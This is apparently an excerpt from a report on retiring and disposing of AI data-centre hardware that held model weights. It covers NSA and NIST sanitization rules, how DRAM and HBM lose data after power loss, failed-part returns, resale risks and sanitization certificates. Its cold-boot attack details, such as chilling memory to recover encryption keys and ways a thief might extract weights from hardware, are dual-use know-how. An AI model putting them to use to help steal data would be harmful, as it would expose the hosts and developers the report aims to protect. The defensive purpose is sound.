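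NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) covered the same three kinds of memory and also required staff to remove the batteries, but it called sanitization "instantaneous" once the power was off. Researchers had published clear evidence against this six years earlier. A technician who still works from this older edition could remove memory from a server and hand it over while it still held data.

The rule excludes several kinds of RAM that keep data without power. The manual lists MRAM, ferroelectric RAM, resistive RAM and NVRAM, a general term for non-volatile RAM. Staff have to disintegrate or burn these.

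The manual doesn't mention HBM, but the one-hour rule should cover it because HBM is a form of DRAM. This is a fairly safe inference, since HBM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, like other DRAM, and differs mainly in how manufacturers stack and connect the chips. NSA invites questions about devices that the manual doesn't cover, and a host with thousands of accelerators to retire should probably get an answer in writing.

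### How quickly DRAM loses its contents

The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away, so the memory controller normally restores it every 64 milliseconds or less. When the power goes off, refreshing stops and each cell drifts towards the value it has when empty. The refresh interval is short because it has to protect the weakest cell among billions, but most cells hold their charge far longer.

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long memory keeps its contents once it is no longer refreshed. They filled the memory of six PCs, made between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, stopped refreshing it and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures, between about 25°C and 44°C, complete data loss took from 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine. They then cooled memory modules to about −50°C with spray from upside-down cans of compressed-air duster.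 Typically, less than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. One module lost 0.17% of its bits after an hour in liquid nitrogen.

These results made cold-boot attacks practical. A thief briefly cuts the power, then either restarts the machine with a small program that copies the memory or moves the modules to another computer. Halderman and colleagues mainly sought encryption keys. They could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key after a tenth of its bits had decayed, because computers store the key next to other values calculated from it.

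Weights have no such redundancy. If 1% of the bits are wrong, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain an error (1 − 0.99⁸), and an error in a leading bit can change a weight drastically. Error-correcting memory might repair many of these errors. Keys are still the more useful target. If the host encrypts its drives in software, the key is in host memory, and a thief who recovers it and takes a drive has the whole model without errors.

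Temperature matters so much because warm cells leak charge faster. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), which also reviews DRAM, equates a retention time of 3 seconds at 45°C with 246 milliseconds at 85°C, so retention time halves with roughly every 11°C of warming. At that rate, it would be about 14 seconds at 20°C and 19 minutes at −50°C. In tests of 368 chips of the low-power DRAM used in phones, *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) found that about ten times as many cells failed for every 10°C of warming.

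By the 2008 measurements, NSA's one-hour wait is ample, at about a hundred times the 35 seconds that the slowest PC took to lose everything. For data to last an hour, someone would have to keep the memory about 75°C colder, somewhere between −30°C and −50°C. Memory doesn't get that cold by accident in a data centre, but the liquid nitrogen test shows that someone could cool it deliberately. Because NSA sets no temperature for the hour, someone trustworthy should stay with the machine.

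Newer chips may hold data longer than the 2008 figures suggest. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) examines how activity in one part of a DRAM chip disturbs data elsewhere, using 216 DDR4 chips (the main type of server memory before DDR5) and four HBM2 chips. For comparison, it also includes tests of memory left powered but idle, without being refreshed. In 16 seconds, apparently at 85°C, one Samsung DDR4 module lost about 416 bits per row. A row on such a module normally has 65,536 bits, so more than 99% survived. If retention time halves with every 11°C rise, the module would take about 11 minutes to lose the same small share at 25°C, and an hour without power would leave a much smaller safety margin.

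However, the module still had power. Yüksel and colleagues explain that DRAM chips apply a negative voltage that reduces leakage, but only while they have power. Memory that is off therefore probably decays much faster, though there seem to be no published measurements of how quickly HBM or DDR5 loses data after a power cut. Accelerator vendors could easily measure this, and hosts should ask for the results. Until then, a machine that is leaving anyway can be kept off overnight with almost no inconvenience.

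### Long-term imprinting

Memory can also keep a faint trace of old data through imprinting. If a cell holds the same value for a long time, its materials may change slightly, and the change remains after the charge has gone. Halderman and colleagues cite earlier advice not to leave a key in one memory location for more than several minutes. Weights stay in one place for as long as the service runs, which can be months, so they meet the conditions for imprinting much better than most data does.

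The danger from imprinting still seems small. *Chypothermia* (2026) explains that such attacks generally require the thief to run their own code on the device afterwards and measure subtle properties of its circuits. The thief would have to do this for a trillion bits on each accelerator, and nobody seems to have published a case of recovering weights this way. NSA's definition of sanitization covers any known recovery technique, so the agency presumably doesn't consider imprinting a usable one for DRAM. A cautious host can run a memory test that writes changing random data for a few hours before retiring the machine.

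### Why HBM is harder to steal than host memory

A server's ordinary memory modules unclip by hand. A thief can cool one, pull it out and put it in another computer within seconds. Servers with error correction often clear their memory when they start, but this doesn't protect a module that has been moved to a different machine.

HBM can't be unclipped from an accelerator, because the manufacturer stacks 8 to 16 memory chips and seals the stack in the same package as the processor. More than a thousand data connections, about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, join the two. To remove a stack, a thief would have to melt the solder at over 200°C. By the halving rule, a cell that holds its data for 3 seconds at 45°C would hold it for about ten microseconds at 245°C. The rule is unreliable that far outside its range, but the weights would certainly be gone.

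This leaves the thief with two options. One is to keep the package whole, chill it, restore the power quickly and read the memory through the accelerator itself. The thief would need firmware that runs their code and doesn't overwrite the memory as it starts, but modern accelerators generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The other is to read the chip from outside. *Chypothermia* proposes using methods such as laser imaging to read data that a chip's memory retains in extreme cold, without running any code on the chip. A stack of a dozen chips would be far harder to read this way than a single chip, because most of the layers are buried. A state laboratory might attempt either option, but it would get only an eighth of the model from each accelerator, and it would have to start within seconds or minutes of the power cut.

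Ordinary host memory is therefore the greater concern. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still treats cold-boot attacks as a concern for modern systems. The best defence is to encrypt all of host memory with a key that exists only inside the processor, which recent server processors can do. The key is lost when the power goes off, and a stolen module then contains only ciphertext. Many processors also scramble data on its way to memory for electrical reasons, but *Dataplant* (2019) reports that researchers have shown scrambling alone to be insecure. It also describes a Trusted Computing Group mechanism that clears memory at shutdown, or at the next start if the machine went down without warning. This mechanism works only if the modules are still in the machine.

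### Parts that keep data without power

Cutting the power does nothing to flash. Exact parts and sizes vary by model, but an eight-accelerator server typically has these:

| Part | Typical capacity | Could it hold weights? | Keys and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | Terabytes | Yes, the whole model | Both |
| Data processing units (network cards with their own processor and operating system) | Up to 100 GB or more | Yes, large pieces | Network and storage keys; traffic logs |
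| Storage controller with a protected cache | A few gigabytes | Yes, recently written pieces | Possibly keys |
| Management controller | Tens of megabytes to several gigabytes | Unlikely | Passwords, event logs, sometimes screen captures |
| Motherboard firmware (UEFI) | Tens of megabytes | Only a trace | Start-up keys and settings |
| Security chip (TPM) | Kilobytes | No | Secrets that can unlock encrypted drives |
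| Accelerator firmware | Megabytes | Only a trace | Device identity, error counts |
| Ordinary network cards and switches | Megabytes | Only a trace | Settings, sometimes addresses |

Data processing units are the easiest to overlook. Staff may take them for ordinary network cards, but some contain a 128 GB solid-state drive, just large enough for one accelerator's 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model. Weights would not normally be stored there, but an administrator might put some there temporarily, and a thief who knows that nobody checks these cards could hide a fragment on one.

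The management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely, is more likely to hold something useful. It runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off. It can store passwords that also work on other servers, so an attacker who buys a retired server might be able to get into those still running. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft on AI data centres has separate sections on threats to management controllers and to UEFI.

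Firmware chips are too small to hold a meaningful share of the weights. A 32 MB chip could hold only about 0.003% of the model. But every chip in the table has room for a 64-byte key.

Server makers such as Dell publish statements of volatility for many of their servers. Besides volatility, a typical statement gives each memory's size and purpose, whether the operating system can write to it, and how to clear it. A host should ask for a statement that covers the exact configuration, because the one for a bare server may leave out accelerators and network cards from another company.

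NSA's rules are hard to apply to devices that contain both volatile and non-volatile memory. An hour without power sanitizes an accelerator's HBM, but its firmware chip is flash, which staff normally have to disintegrate or burn. The manual has no entry for accelerator boards. For office printers, NSA has staff remove any non-volatile memory and sanitize it separately, and the same approach would make sense for accelerators. But removing a soldered chip usually leaves the accelerator unusable, so a classified site may have to choose between destroying its accelerators and keeping them. A commercial host can usually just rewrite the firmware.

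### Retiring an eight-accelerator server

If the host is about to remove a working server from the room where it ran the model, any step that needs a command has to happen before someone cuts the power.

1. List every part that can store data, with serial numbers, and compare the list with the statement of volatility. The server can report most of its own parts while it is running, and staff will need the list later to show that nothing is missing.
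2. Turn off crash dumps and swap, then stop the model normally. A crash at this stage could write weights to a drive.
3. Copy any logs that the host has to keep, because later steps erase them.
4. Cancel the server's passwords, certificates and keys on every other system that accepts them. If a chip escapes the later steps, its secrets will no longer open anything.
5. Overwrite the accelerators' memory and the host memory with random data. This removes the weights while the machine is still under guard, and it doesn't rely on decay.
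6. Purge the drives, including any inside data processing units. Purge commands need a working server or a separate test bench, and the drives are then much less dangerous if one goes missing.
7. Clear the security chip, then restore the network cards, motherboard firmware and management controller to factory settings with firmware from the manufacturer. Staff should leave the management controller until last, because they may need it for the other parts.
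8. Shut the server down, unplug every power cable and hold down the power button. Large servers have several power supplies, and one forgotten cable keeps parts of the machine running.
9. Open the case and remove all batteries, including the coin cell on the motherboard and any that protect a storage cache. NSA's rule requires this, and the hour should start only when the last battery is out.
10. Leave the server at room temperature for at least an hour, and preferably overnight, with two people watching or in a locked room. This is when someone with a can of duster could still recover something.
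11. Remove the drives and any other storage that comes out, and check each serial number against the list from step 1. These parts may have to stay on the site or go to the shredder even if the rest of the server leaves.
12. Remove labels that show what the server was for, and keep the boards in custody until the responsible official approves their release. A label that names the model or the customer tells a thief which machines are worth the trouble.

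All this takes a few hours of staff time, plus the wait, which a whole row of servers can go through at once. If a server won't start, most of the commands fail. Staff can still cancel its keys, remove the power and take out the drives, but they can't overwrite memory, purge anything built into the boards or reset the management controller. They have to treat every non-volatile part as if it still holds the last data it stored.

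## Failed, returned and resold hardware

A server that works until its planned retirement can go through all of those steps in order, but many parts fail and leave the rack earlier. Staff want a replacement installed the same day, the manufacturer may want the old part back, and the part may no longer accept an erase command. Every week, staff at a large cluster have to decide what to do with such a part.

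### How many parts fail

Most public failure data comes from training, where one fault can stop a job that runs on thousands of accelerators, so engineers record the cause. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that one such job, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, repeats Meta's breakdown of the causes. Faults in the accelerators or the links between them caused 30.1% of the interruptions, and faults in HBM caused another 17.2%. Together, these faults caused about 198 interruptions. At that rate, they would cause about 1,340 in a full year, or roughly 8 for every 100 accelerators.

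An interruption does not always lead to a replacement. *Leto* (2026), a proposal for restarting failed training jobs faster, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which 22.7% of failures went away when engineers restarted on the same hardware. It also cites a study of 256 accelerators in which the share was 73%. These figures differ too much to estimate replacements from the number of interruptions with much confidence.

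A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 accelerators. Of the 678 interruptions it classifies, 155 came from HBM and 59 from other accelerator faults. Another 122 are listed under "PCIe device", a category that includes both accelerators and solid-state drives. If each server had eight accelerators, accelerator faults caused between 3 and 5 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators, depending on how many of those 122 they account for.

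The newer rate is lower partly because Meta now isolates malfunctioning accelerators aggressively. An accelerator that staff remove before it stops a job isn't counted as an interruption, so removals may have fallen less than interruptions. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had similar hardware failure rates, at 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

There is less data on drives. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 30 interruptions to solid-state drives, which is about 37 a year per 1,000 servers, or 188 if the whole mixed category was drives. Neither rate includes drives in object storage, which can fail without causing an interruption. Manufacturers typically quote a mean time between failures of 2 to 2.5 million hours for data centre drives, or about 0.4% of drives failing each year, but there seems to be no recent public figure for the failure rate of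 drives in AI clusters.

At these rates, a site with 1,000 eight-accelerator servers would have roughly 250 to 650 accelerator faults a year. Even if a restart fixed half of them, staff would remove several accelerators a week, plus a drive every two to ten days. A classified site with ten servers might remove only a few accelerators and at most one drive a year, so staff could forget the procedure between failures.

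### What happens to a failed drive

When a drive starts to report errors, the storage system usually rebuilds its data on a spare. Staff try a restart or a firmware update, and may ask the manufacturer for help. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its DGX servers, require customers to provide diagnostic information and remote access when NVIDIA reasonably requests them. A list of error counts is harmless, but a memory dump could contain weights, so staff should check the files before sending them.

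If the drive still responds, staff should purge it before removing it. Some failures make this difficult. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put a growing number of Meta's drives into read-only mode. This is close to the worst case for custody, because anyone who plugs the drive in may still be able to read it, while the host may be unable to erase it. Block erase and cryptographic erase both change what is in the drive's flash, so a read-only drive may reject both commands.

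Once the drive is out, two people should record its serial number, the slot it came from and the result of the purge, then seal it in a numbered bag and lock it in a cabinet. A thief would need about 22 random drives to reassemble a model that the host has split across eight drives. The 1,000-server site would collect that many in six weeks to seven months, so it should empty the cabinet at least monthly.

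Under its warranty, NVIDIA often ships a replacement before it receives the failed part. The customer then has ten days from delivery of the replacement to hand the old part to the carrier. After that, NVIDIA bills the customer for the replacement at list price, unless it has granted an extension or waived the return. The customer is responsible for removing any data before returning the part. NVIDIA may use refurbished parts for repairs, so a part that one customer returns could end up in another customer's machine.

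A drive that can't be purged isn't safe to return, and NIST advises against releasing even a purged drive if it held highly sensitive data. A host without a retention agreement should therefore keep the failed drive, destroy it and pay for the replacement. The replacement costs little compared with the value of the weights, but technicians need to know in advance that the host will pay for it. Otherwise, a technician with a dead drive and a ten-day return deadline might well send it back unpurged.

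### What happens to a failed accelerator

Staff first have to find out whether an accelerator has really failed, because the hardware can close off a damaged region of HBM and keep using the rest. On some H100-generation accelerators, NVIDIA can also permanently disable a faulty memory channel by setting fuses during the tests that come before a return. The accelerator then goes back into service.

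This repair changes the measurements that the accelerator reports during attestation, and drivers older than a certain version reject them. NVIDIA tells customers that an attestation failure may come from the repair rather than a security breach. A developer checking remotely would need the host's repair records to determine the cause.

Sources disagree about how often memory causes faults. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites ByteDance data from more than 10,000 accelerators in which memory errors made up 38.9% of faults. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an academic supercomputer, and found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the accelerator. The teams studied different machines and counted different things. *Leto* also cites a finding that H100s have uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s,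 perhaps because H100s have more memory.

The cause of a failure matters much less for the custody of an accelerator than for that of a drive. Staff can't overwrite a closed-off region of HBM, or any of the HBM on a dead accelerator, but the contents fade once the power is off. After the hour's wait without power, a failed accelerator is about as safe to send back as a working one.

The working parts removed along with a failed accelerator pose a greater risk than the accelerator itself. When a server failed during the training of *LLM360 K2* (2025), which used 480 accelerators, the team immediately replaced the whole server with one of four spares. The Delta study estimates that a large system needs 5–20% more machines than it uses to cover such failures. Swapping whole servers gets the model running again quickly, but a fault in one accelerator then sends seven working accelerators and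 perhaps ten working drives full of weights to the repair bench with it.

NVIDIA also decides whether to replace a part or the whole machine. If it asks for the whole machine, staff should remove every component that stores data before sending it back. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has separate procedures for replacing cache drives, boot drives, memory modules and network cards, so removing them is ordinary maintenance.

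### Paying to keep failed parts

Many manufacturers sell the right to keep a failed part and still get a free replacement. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* lists two versions of this service, one for solid-state drives and a "comprehensive" one. Despite its name, the comprehensive version excludes solid-state drives, according to the British reseller Scan's *NVIDIA PNY DGX A100 3-Year Comprehensive Media Retention Service*. A host that buys only this more expensive version would still have to return failed solid-state drives to NVIDIA, and those are the parts most likely to hold a complete model.

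Aztek Computers' *Nvidia DGX H200 8X 141GB* lists the drive service for one server at about $4,900, and CompSource's *Dgx H200 8x 141gb Ext* lists the comprehensive service at about $103,000, though the two prices may cover different periods. CompSource's part number suggests a five-year term. At the rates above, eight accelerators would have between one and three faults in that time, so the host would pay at least $30,000 for each failed accelerator it kept, although the price also covers other boards.

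For unclassified weights, the cheap service is clearly worth buying and the expensive one usually isn't, because the accelerators can be returned. A host should decide this before buying the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), customers could buy comprehensive retention at launch only with the machine or when renewing their support.

Hosts that run NVIDIA accelerators in another company's servers also need to read that company's terms. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), NVIDIA helps diagnose the accelerator, but the customer must get the replacement through the server's manufacturer. For a machine like Venado, the relevant terms are probably HPE's.

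Classified sites normally can't let drives or the flash chips on their accelerators leave intact, so they need either retention for everything or a budget for replacing it. They also benefit from keeping spares on site, because deliveries to a guarded building take time. NVIDIA sells on-site spares that customers manage themselves.

When a customer shreds a failed drive, the manufacturer can't refurbish it or open it to see what broke. A fault that affects thousands of machines may then look like bad luck at each site. The bug that made Meta's drives read-only is the kind of problem a manufacturer wants to find early. If every customer shredded its failed drives, the manufacturer would have to work from error logs.

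Even the logs can be a problem, since NSA's definition of sanitization includes removing activity logs along with data and labels. The site could have a security officer review the logs and release the harmless ones, or let a cleared engineer from the manufacturer test the part inside the building. Either arrangement would also benefit the site, since finding the cause of a failure could help prevent it in future drives.

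### Leased and colocated machines

Destroying hardware is simplest for a host that owns it. A leasing company expects its servers back complete and in working order, and normally charges for missing parts. If the lease doesn't mention drives, the host may find at the end of the lease that it has agreed to return the same drives it promised the developer it would destroy.

The host and the leasing company can avoid this by agreeing at the start that the host will keep the original drives and return the servers with new ones. The host could also lease servers without drives and buy its own. The lease should say who supplies clean firmware and what happens to parts that fail during the lease, because the leasing company may have its own warranty with the manufacturer. Some cloud companies have also borrowed money against their accelerators, and the lender may have to agree before they shred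 any.

Leases also end on a fixed date. A host that returns expensive machines late pays extra rent, so it has a reason to skip the overnight wait or give up on a drive that takes three attempts to purge. It should plan to stop running the model a week or two before the lease ends, to leave time for erasure.

In a colocated data centre, the landlord owns the building and the tenant owns the machines, so the tenant can destroy any of them. But a tenant with no staff nearby can lose custody of failed parts if it relies on the landlord's technicians to replace them, a service landlords often call "remote hands". A failed drive then goes to the landlord's storeroom, and the landlord may have no contract with the developer and no idea what was on the drive. A tenant that holds frontier weights should send its own staff to replace failed drives, or at least have the landlord leave the drives in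 the rack until its staff arrive.

### The second-hand market

Working accelerators keep much of their value for years, which makes resale tempting. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, forecasts that large numbers of AI servers will reach end of life around 2029 to 2031. Many will go to companies that specialise in retiring equipment and resell what they can.

Buyers of a used DGX machine lose NVIDIA's support, which ends when the owner transfers the machine. But demand is strong among people who can't buy new accelerators legally. A letter to NVIDIA about the diversion of chips to China, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites US Justice Department cases alleging exports or attempted exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, and the diversion of $510 million in servers. These cases allege illegal exports rather than ordinary resale, but used accelerators are attractive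 to the same buyers.

A host should therefore assume that the final owner of its old hardware will be a state with a good laboratory, and sell only what it would be willing to let that laboratory examine. It should also tell the developer which accelerators it has sold. The developer should take them off any list of machines it trusts, because they are still genuine NVIDIA parts and can pass attestation.

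### Which boards to shred

Suppose a used accelerator would sell for $20,000 and the weights are worth $200 million, the figure used earlier for drives. Shredding accelerators is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one leak of the whole model for every 10,000 shredded.

An H100 card probably cannot retain a frontier model's weights after an hour without power, because only its firmware flash still holds data. The product brief for the plug-in version of the card, copied by Manuals.plus, lists that chip as 8 megabits, or 1 MB. That is a millionth of the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

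A classified site that treats the chip like any other flash memory gives up a $20,000 board because of a part that costs about a dollar. This would be wasteful for a commercial host that only wants to protect weights.

For unclassified machines, a reasonable division looks like this:

| Part | If it still works | If it is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Purge it and reuse it on site, then destroy it | Destroy it |
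| Accelerator | Cut the power for an hour, rewrite the firmware, then sell or return it | Cut the power for an hour, then return or recycle it |
| Ordinary memory module | Cut the power for an hour, then sell or return it | The same |
| Ordinary network card | Rewrite the firmware, then sell it | Return it if the manufacturer confirms that it keeps no user data |
| Data processing unit | Purge its storage and reset it, or remove the storage | Remove the storage, or destroy the card if the storage is soldered on |
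| Motherboard | Clear the security chip and reset the management controller | Cancel its passwords and keys elsewhere, then destroy it |

The dead motherboard is the only item the table marks for destruction that probably never held weights. It may hold passwords that nobody can now erase, and its resale value is too low to justify the risk.

The manufacturer can settle most doubts about network cards. A reply in *Letter of Vloatility* [sic], a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains how to request a statement of volatility for a particular card. The statement should also show whether the card keeps any user data. A host is more likely to get a useful answer if it asks before committing to a large order.

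### How much working equipment gets destroyed

The best-known figures on how much working equipment is destroyed come from Blancco, which sells erasure software and so benefits when organisations worry about destroying too much. For Blancco's *2026 State of Data Sanitization Report* (2026), a research agency surveyed 1,460 managers at large companies and public bodies in nine countries. The managers said that 44% of the data centre equipment their organisations destroyed still worked. Blancco's 2025 survey found up to 47% across all kinds of device, according to Resource Recycling (2025).

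These numbers are believable, but they don't show that the destruction was a mistake. Resource Recycling reports that data centre equipment was destroyed at an average age of about three years and eight months, and much of it may have been due for replacement anyway. The survey also doesn't separate accelerators from drives. A drive that held frontier weights should be shredded even if it still works, and it would count towards the 44%.

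Blancco also found that 99% of organisations that had deployed AI tools said they had destroyed at least some devices as a result. This is harder to believe, because nearly every company with more than 5,000 employees destroys some old equipment each year, and the managers probably could not tell which laptops they shredded because of AI.

The survey also provides some support for destruction. Of the 38% of organisations that reported a data leak in the past year, 32% blamed reused devices that still held data, which is about one in eight of all organisations surveyed. Blancco would recommend better erasure software, but shredding the devices would also have prevented these leaks.

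Destruction is becoming more expensive, however. Blancco cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that memory and solid-state drive prices will rise by a combined 130% by the end of 2026. If second-hand prices rose as much, the $1,000 drive in the earlier calculation would sell for $2,300. For weights worth $200 million, destroying the drive would then have to prevent a leak once in 87,000 cases to be worthwhile, instead of once in 200,000. The invented risk in that calculation was one in 100,000, so selling the drive would be slightly better than destroying it. For weights worth $1 billion, the break-even would be about one in 435,000, so destroying the drive would still be better.

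## Who certifies that hardware was sanitized

A developer outside the building can't watch a drive being shredded, so it relies on a record that someone else signs. In a classified facility the signer is usually a security officer who answers to the government, but in a commercial data centre it may be a technician at a disposal company the developer doesn't know.

### Signatures in a classified facility

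NSA's 2026 manual divides the process into three steps: sanitization, administrative declassification and release. A separate document on handling storage media, Policy 6-22, covers the approvals. Its 2017 edition, updated in 2019, names the people involved (NSA, 2017), but some details may have changed in the newer edition from August 2023.

Under the 2019 text, a drive from a classified server goes through these hands:

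1. Someone asks to sanitize the drive. Three people have to agree: the requester's supervisor, the system owner (the official responsible for the computer system) and the information system security officer, who handles the system's security from day to day.
2. Operators destroy the drive. The security officer does this personally or supervises it.
3. At least two people verify the result.
4. The supervisor, the system owner and the security officer approve the administrative declassification of the remains. The security officer records the drive's type, manufacturer, model and serial number, the classification of its data, the procedure, the names of the operators and verifiers, the reason for release, the recipient and the date.
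5. The security officer gives the final permission for the remains to leave, and keeps a copy of the authorization.

If staff can't sanitize a device, it can't leave.

The process requires many signatures, but the operators may also count as the verifiers. Two people can shred a drive and confirm each other's work, and one of them can be the security officer who later writes the record and releases the debris. The supervisor and the system owner also sign, but they may see only the paperwork. A host that holds frontier weights could require that at least one verifier took no part in the destruction, which would take an hour of somebody's time.

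Nobody on the list works for the developer. The system owner is responsible for the computer system but not for a company's model stored on it, and the policy doesn't require anyone to send the developer a copy of the record.

The policy covers only NSA's own systems. The manual refers people elsewhere to their local security office for guidance on administrative declassification, so the titles and forms at a site like Los Alamos will differ.

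Defense Department sites are also inspected. According to STIG Viewer's *Classified Destruction* (2026), inspectors check that a site tests its degaussers, locks up obsolete classified equipment until disposal and protects it in transit. A site without its own machines must arrange to take its drives to NSA or another defence organisation. This checklist item covers equipment and plans, so a site could pass it without anyone comparing the drives it destroyed with those it once had. The version dated June 2026 still cites the 2020 edition of NSA's manual, which NSA had replaced four months earlier.

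### Declassifying the debris

NSA defines administrative declassification as the owner's decision, after considering the risk, to downgrade the remains of a properly sanitized device to unclassified. The decision applies to the remains of the device, not the information that was on it. According to a note in NSA's manual, the term is unrelated to "declassification" in Executive Order 13526, which sets out when the government may stop protecting a secret.

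Suppose an agency trains a commercial model on weapons data, stores the result on a drive and later burns the drive. Once the officials have signed off on declassifying the drive, a recycler with no clearance can collect the ash. The retrained model is still classified, as is every other drive that holds it. The model's developer does not gain any right to see what the agency did with the model when the agency "declassifies" its old drives.

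If the agency never changed the weights, they play no part in the decision. The officials ask only whether the debris could reveal the government's secrets, and nobody who signs has to know that the drive held a model.

The heading "Destroy" on the third column of the manual's summary tables is a smaller source of confusion, because by that stage the drive is already in pieces and staff only have to treat the residue as unclassified waste.

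### What NIST's certificate records

Outside classified facilities, the usual record is a certificate of sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend one for each device, on paper or in electronic form. Their 2025 draft lists these fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The device | Manufacturer, model, serial number, the organisation's own property number if it has one, type of media, and the user or computer it came from |
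| Sensitivity | Confidentiality category before and after sanitization (both optional) |
| The work | Method (clear, purge or destroy), technique, tool and version, and how staff verified the result |
| Destination | Where the device goes next, if known |
| The people who verify and validate | Name, position, date, location, contact details and signature |

According to BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, the sample form in the final edition adds fields for validation and for whether the device was working or damaged. The second field is useful because staff can't purge a dead drive, so a certificate that says they did is worth questioning.

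A completed certificate is evidence of who used which method on which device, and when. It does not guarantee that the data is unrecoverable, because the signer may be mistaken or may be relying on a drive that misreports its own erasure, as one did in the San Diego tests. BitRaser, which sells software that produces such certificates, nevertheless describes them as a guarantee that nobody can recover the data.

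The certificate also can't show that no other copy existed. It has no field for what the device held, so a developer can't tell from the certificates which drives held its weights. The 2014 form had fields for whether the data had been backed up, and where. BitRaser's comparison shows that the final form dropped both, though Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft still mentioned backups as something an organisation may record. For frontier weights, the host should add both fields back.

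The draft lets organisations skip the sanitization certificate for large numbers of devices that hold data of very low confidentiality. The FIPS 199 rating that determines how a host erases a drive therefore also affects whether the host leaves a record of the erasure.

Software can fill in much of the form. A sample certificate in Oracle's documentation gives the start and end times of an erasure that took 2 minutes and 21 seconds, the server's chassis number, and the model, serial number, size and status of each part. A program that reads serial numbers from the drives avoids typing errors, but it lists only the drives it finds, so it omits any drive that someone removed the day before.

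Destruction leaves a weaker record than erasure does. BitRaser points out that when a host shreds a drive, staff have to enter all the details themselves. If they copy the wrong serial number, nobody can correct it from the debris.

### Certificates need an inventory

Chandramouli and Hibbard write that a certificate's value depends on the records an organisation keeps throughout a device's life. They suggest making an entry when the device arrives, when it leaves where it was last used, and when it reaches the sanitization site. Without the earlier entries, the certificates show only that somebody sanitized certain devices, not that the organisation sanitized all of them.

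For example, a cluster might start with 1,000 drives and receive 70 replacements over three years, for a total of 1,070. When it closes, the host has 1,064 certificates, all of them genuine. The host can discover that six drives are missing only by comparing the serial numbers on the certificates with the arrival list. It may then find that technicians returned four of the six under warranty, but the other two would remain unexplained.

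An inventory can also list items that are not there. In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos could not find two classified computer disks listed in the laboratory's records. The director suspended classified work, then suspended almost all work after a laser injured an intern's eye the same week. The Energy Department also halted the use of removable classified media at its other sites. Some of the laboratory's work did not resume for months, and estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

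In January 2005, the department announced that the disks had never existed. Staff had only prepared barcodes for them and entered the barcodes in the inventory. The department still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory by $5.8 million because the search had exposed weak controls.

The laboratory did well to notice two missing items in a large collection and take them seriously. Its mistake was allowing a record to be created before the item existed. A host can avoid this by creating each record from the serial number the drive reports when staff first plug it in.

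The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a disk never existed, since investigators needed about six months to establish this for two disks. A host that found a stray entry for a drive of frontier weights would face the same problem, while the developer demanded to know whether its model had been stolen.

### Cloud companies and their contractors

The large cloud companies mostly destroy or erase drives in their own buildings. Amazon Web Services says it decommissions storage devices with techniques from NIST SP 800-88, and keeps devices that held customer data under its control until they are decommissioned. Google says it erases retired drives, verifies the result, and crushes and shreds any drive it can't erase. Microsoft also refers to SP 800-88 for wiping, and says it destroys drives it can't wipe.

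These policies are sensible, but none of them seems to entitle a customer to a certificate for the drives that held its data. This is because each drive holds fragments from many customers, so a certificate for one drive could concern hundreds of them, who have no reason to know about each other.

Customers get audit reports, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm describes a company's security controls and tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. One of the standard SOC 2 criteria covers the disposal of equipment that holds data. For US government cloud services, an independent assessor tests the media sanitization control in NIST SP 800-53. SP 800-53 also has an optional control requiring two authorized people for each sanitization, but NIST leaves it out of its standard baselines, including the one for high-impact systems.

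Auditors test a sample. If a host mishandles one drive in a hundred, an auditor who checks the records of 25 drives will see nothing wrong 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). A larger sample helps, but an auditor who samples from the list of destroyed drives can't find a stolen drive, because it isn't on the list. Sampling from the list of purchased drives would be better, and a developer could ask the host which list its auditor uses.

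Smaller hosts often hire a disposal contractor, and many contractors are certified to R2v3, a standard for electronics recyclers. Its test for erased data is fairly weak. According to *Are you NIST 800-88 compliant is now the wrong question*, a blog post by the vendor Vibrant, the test requires that commercial recovery software be unable to recover the data, and the body behind the standard deliberately set this requirement below NIST's purge level. The San Diego researchers' chip reader would go well beyond such software. Vibrant adds that a contractor can truthfully claim both R2v3 certification and compliance with SP 800-88 while still following the 2014 edition of SP 800-88.

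R2v3 has stronger documentation requirements. According to BitRaser, a certified contractor that sends equipment to another company for sanitization must check that the other company supplies evidence of destruction for every item that holds data.

### Morgan Stanley's drives

To dispose of the equipment from two data centres it closed in 2016, the bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company sold thousands of the bank's devices to a third party, and that some of them ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. In 2017, a man in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives wrote to tell the bank that he could read its data.

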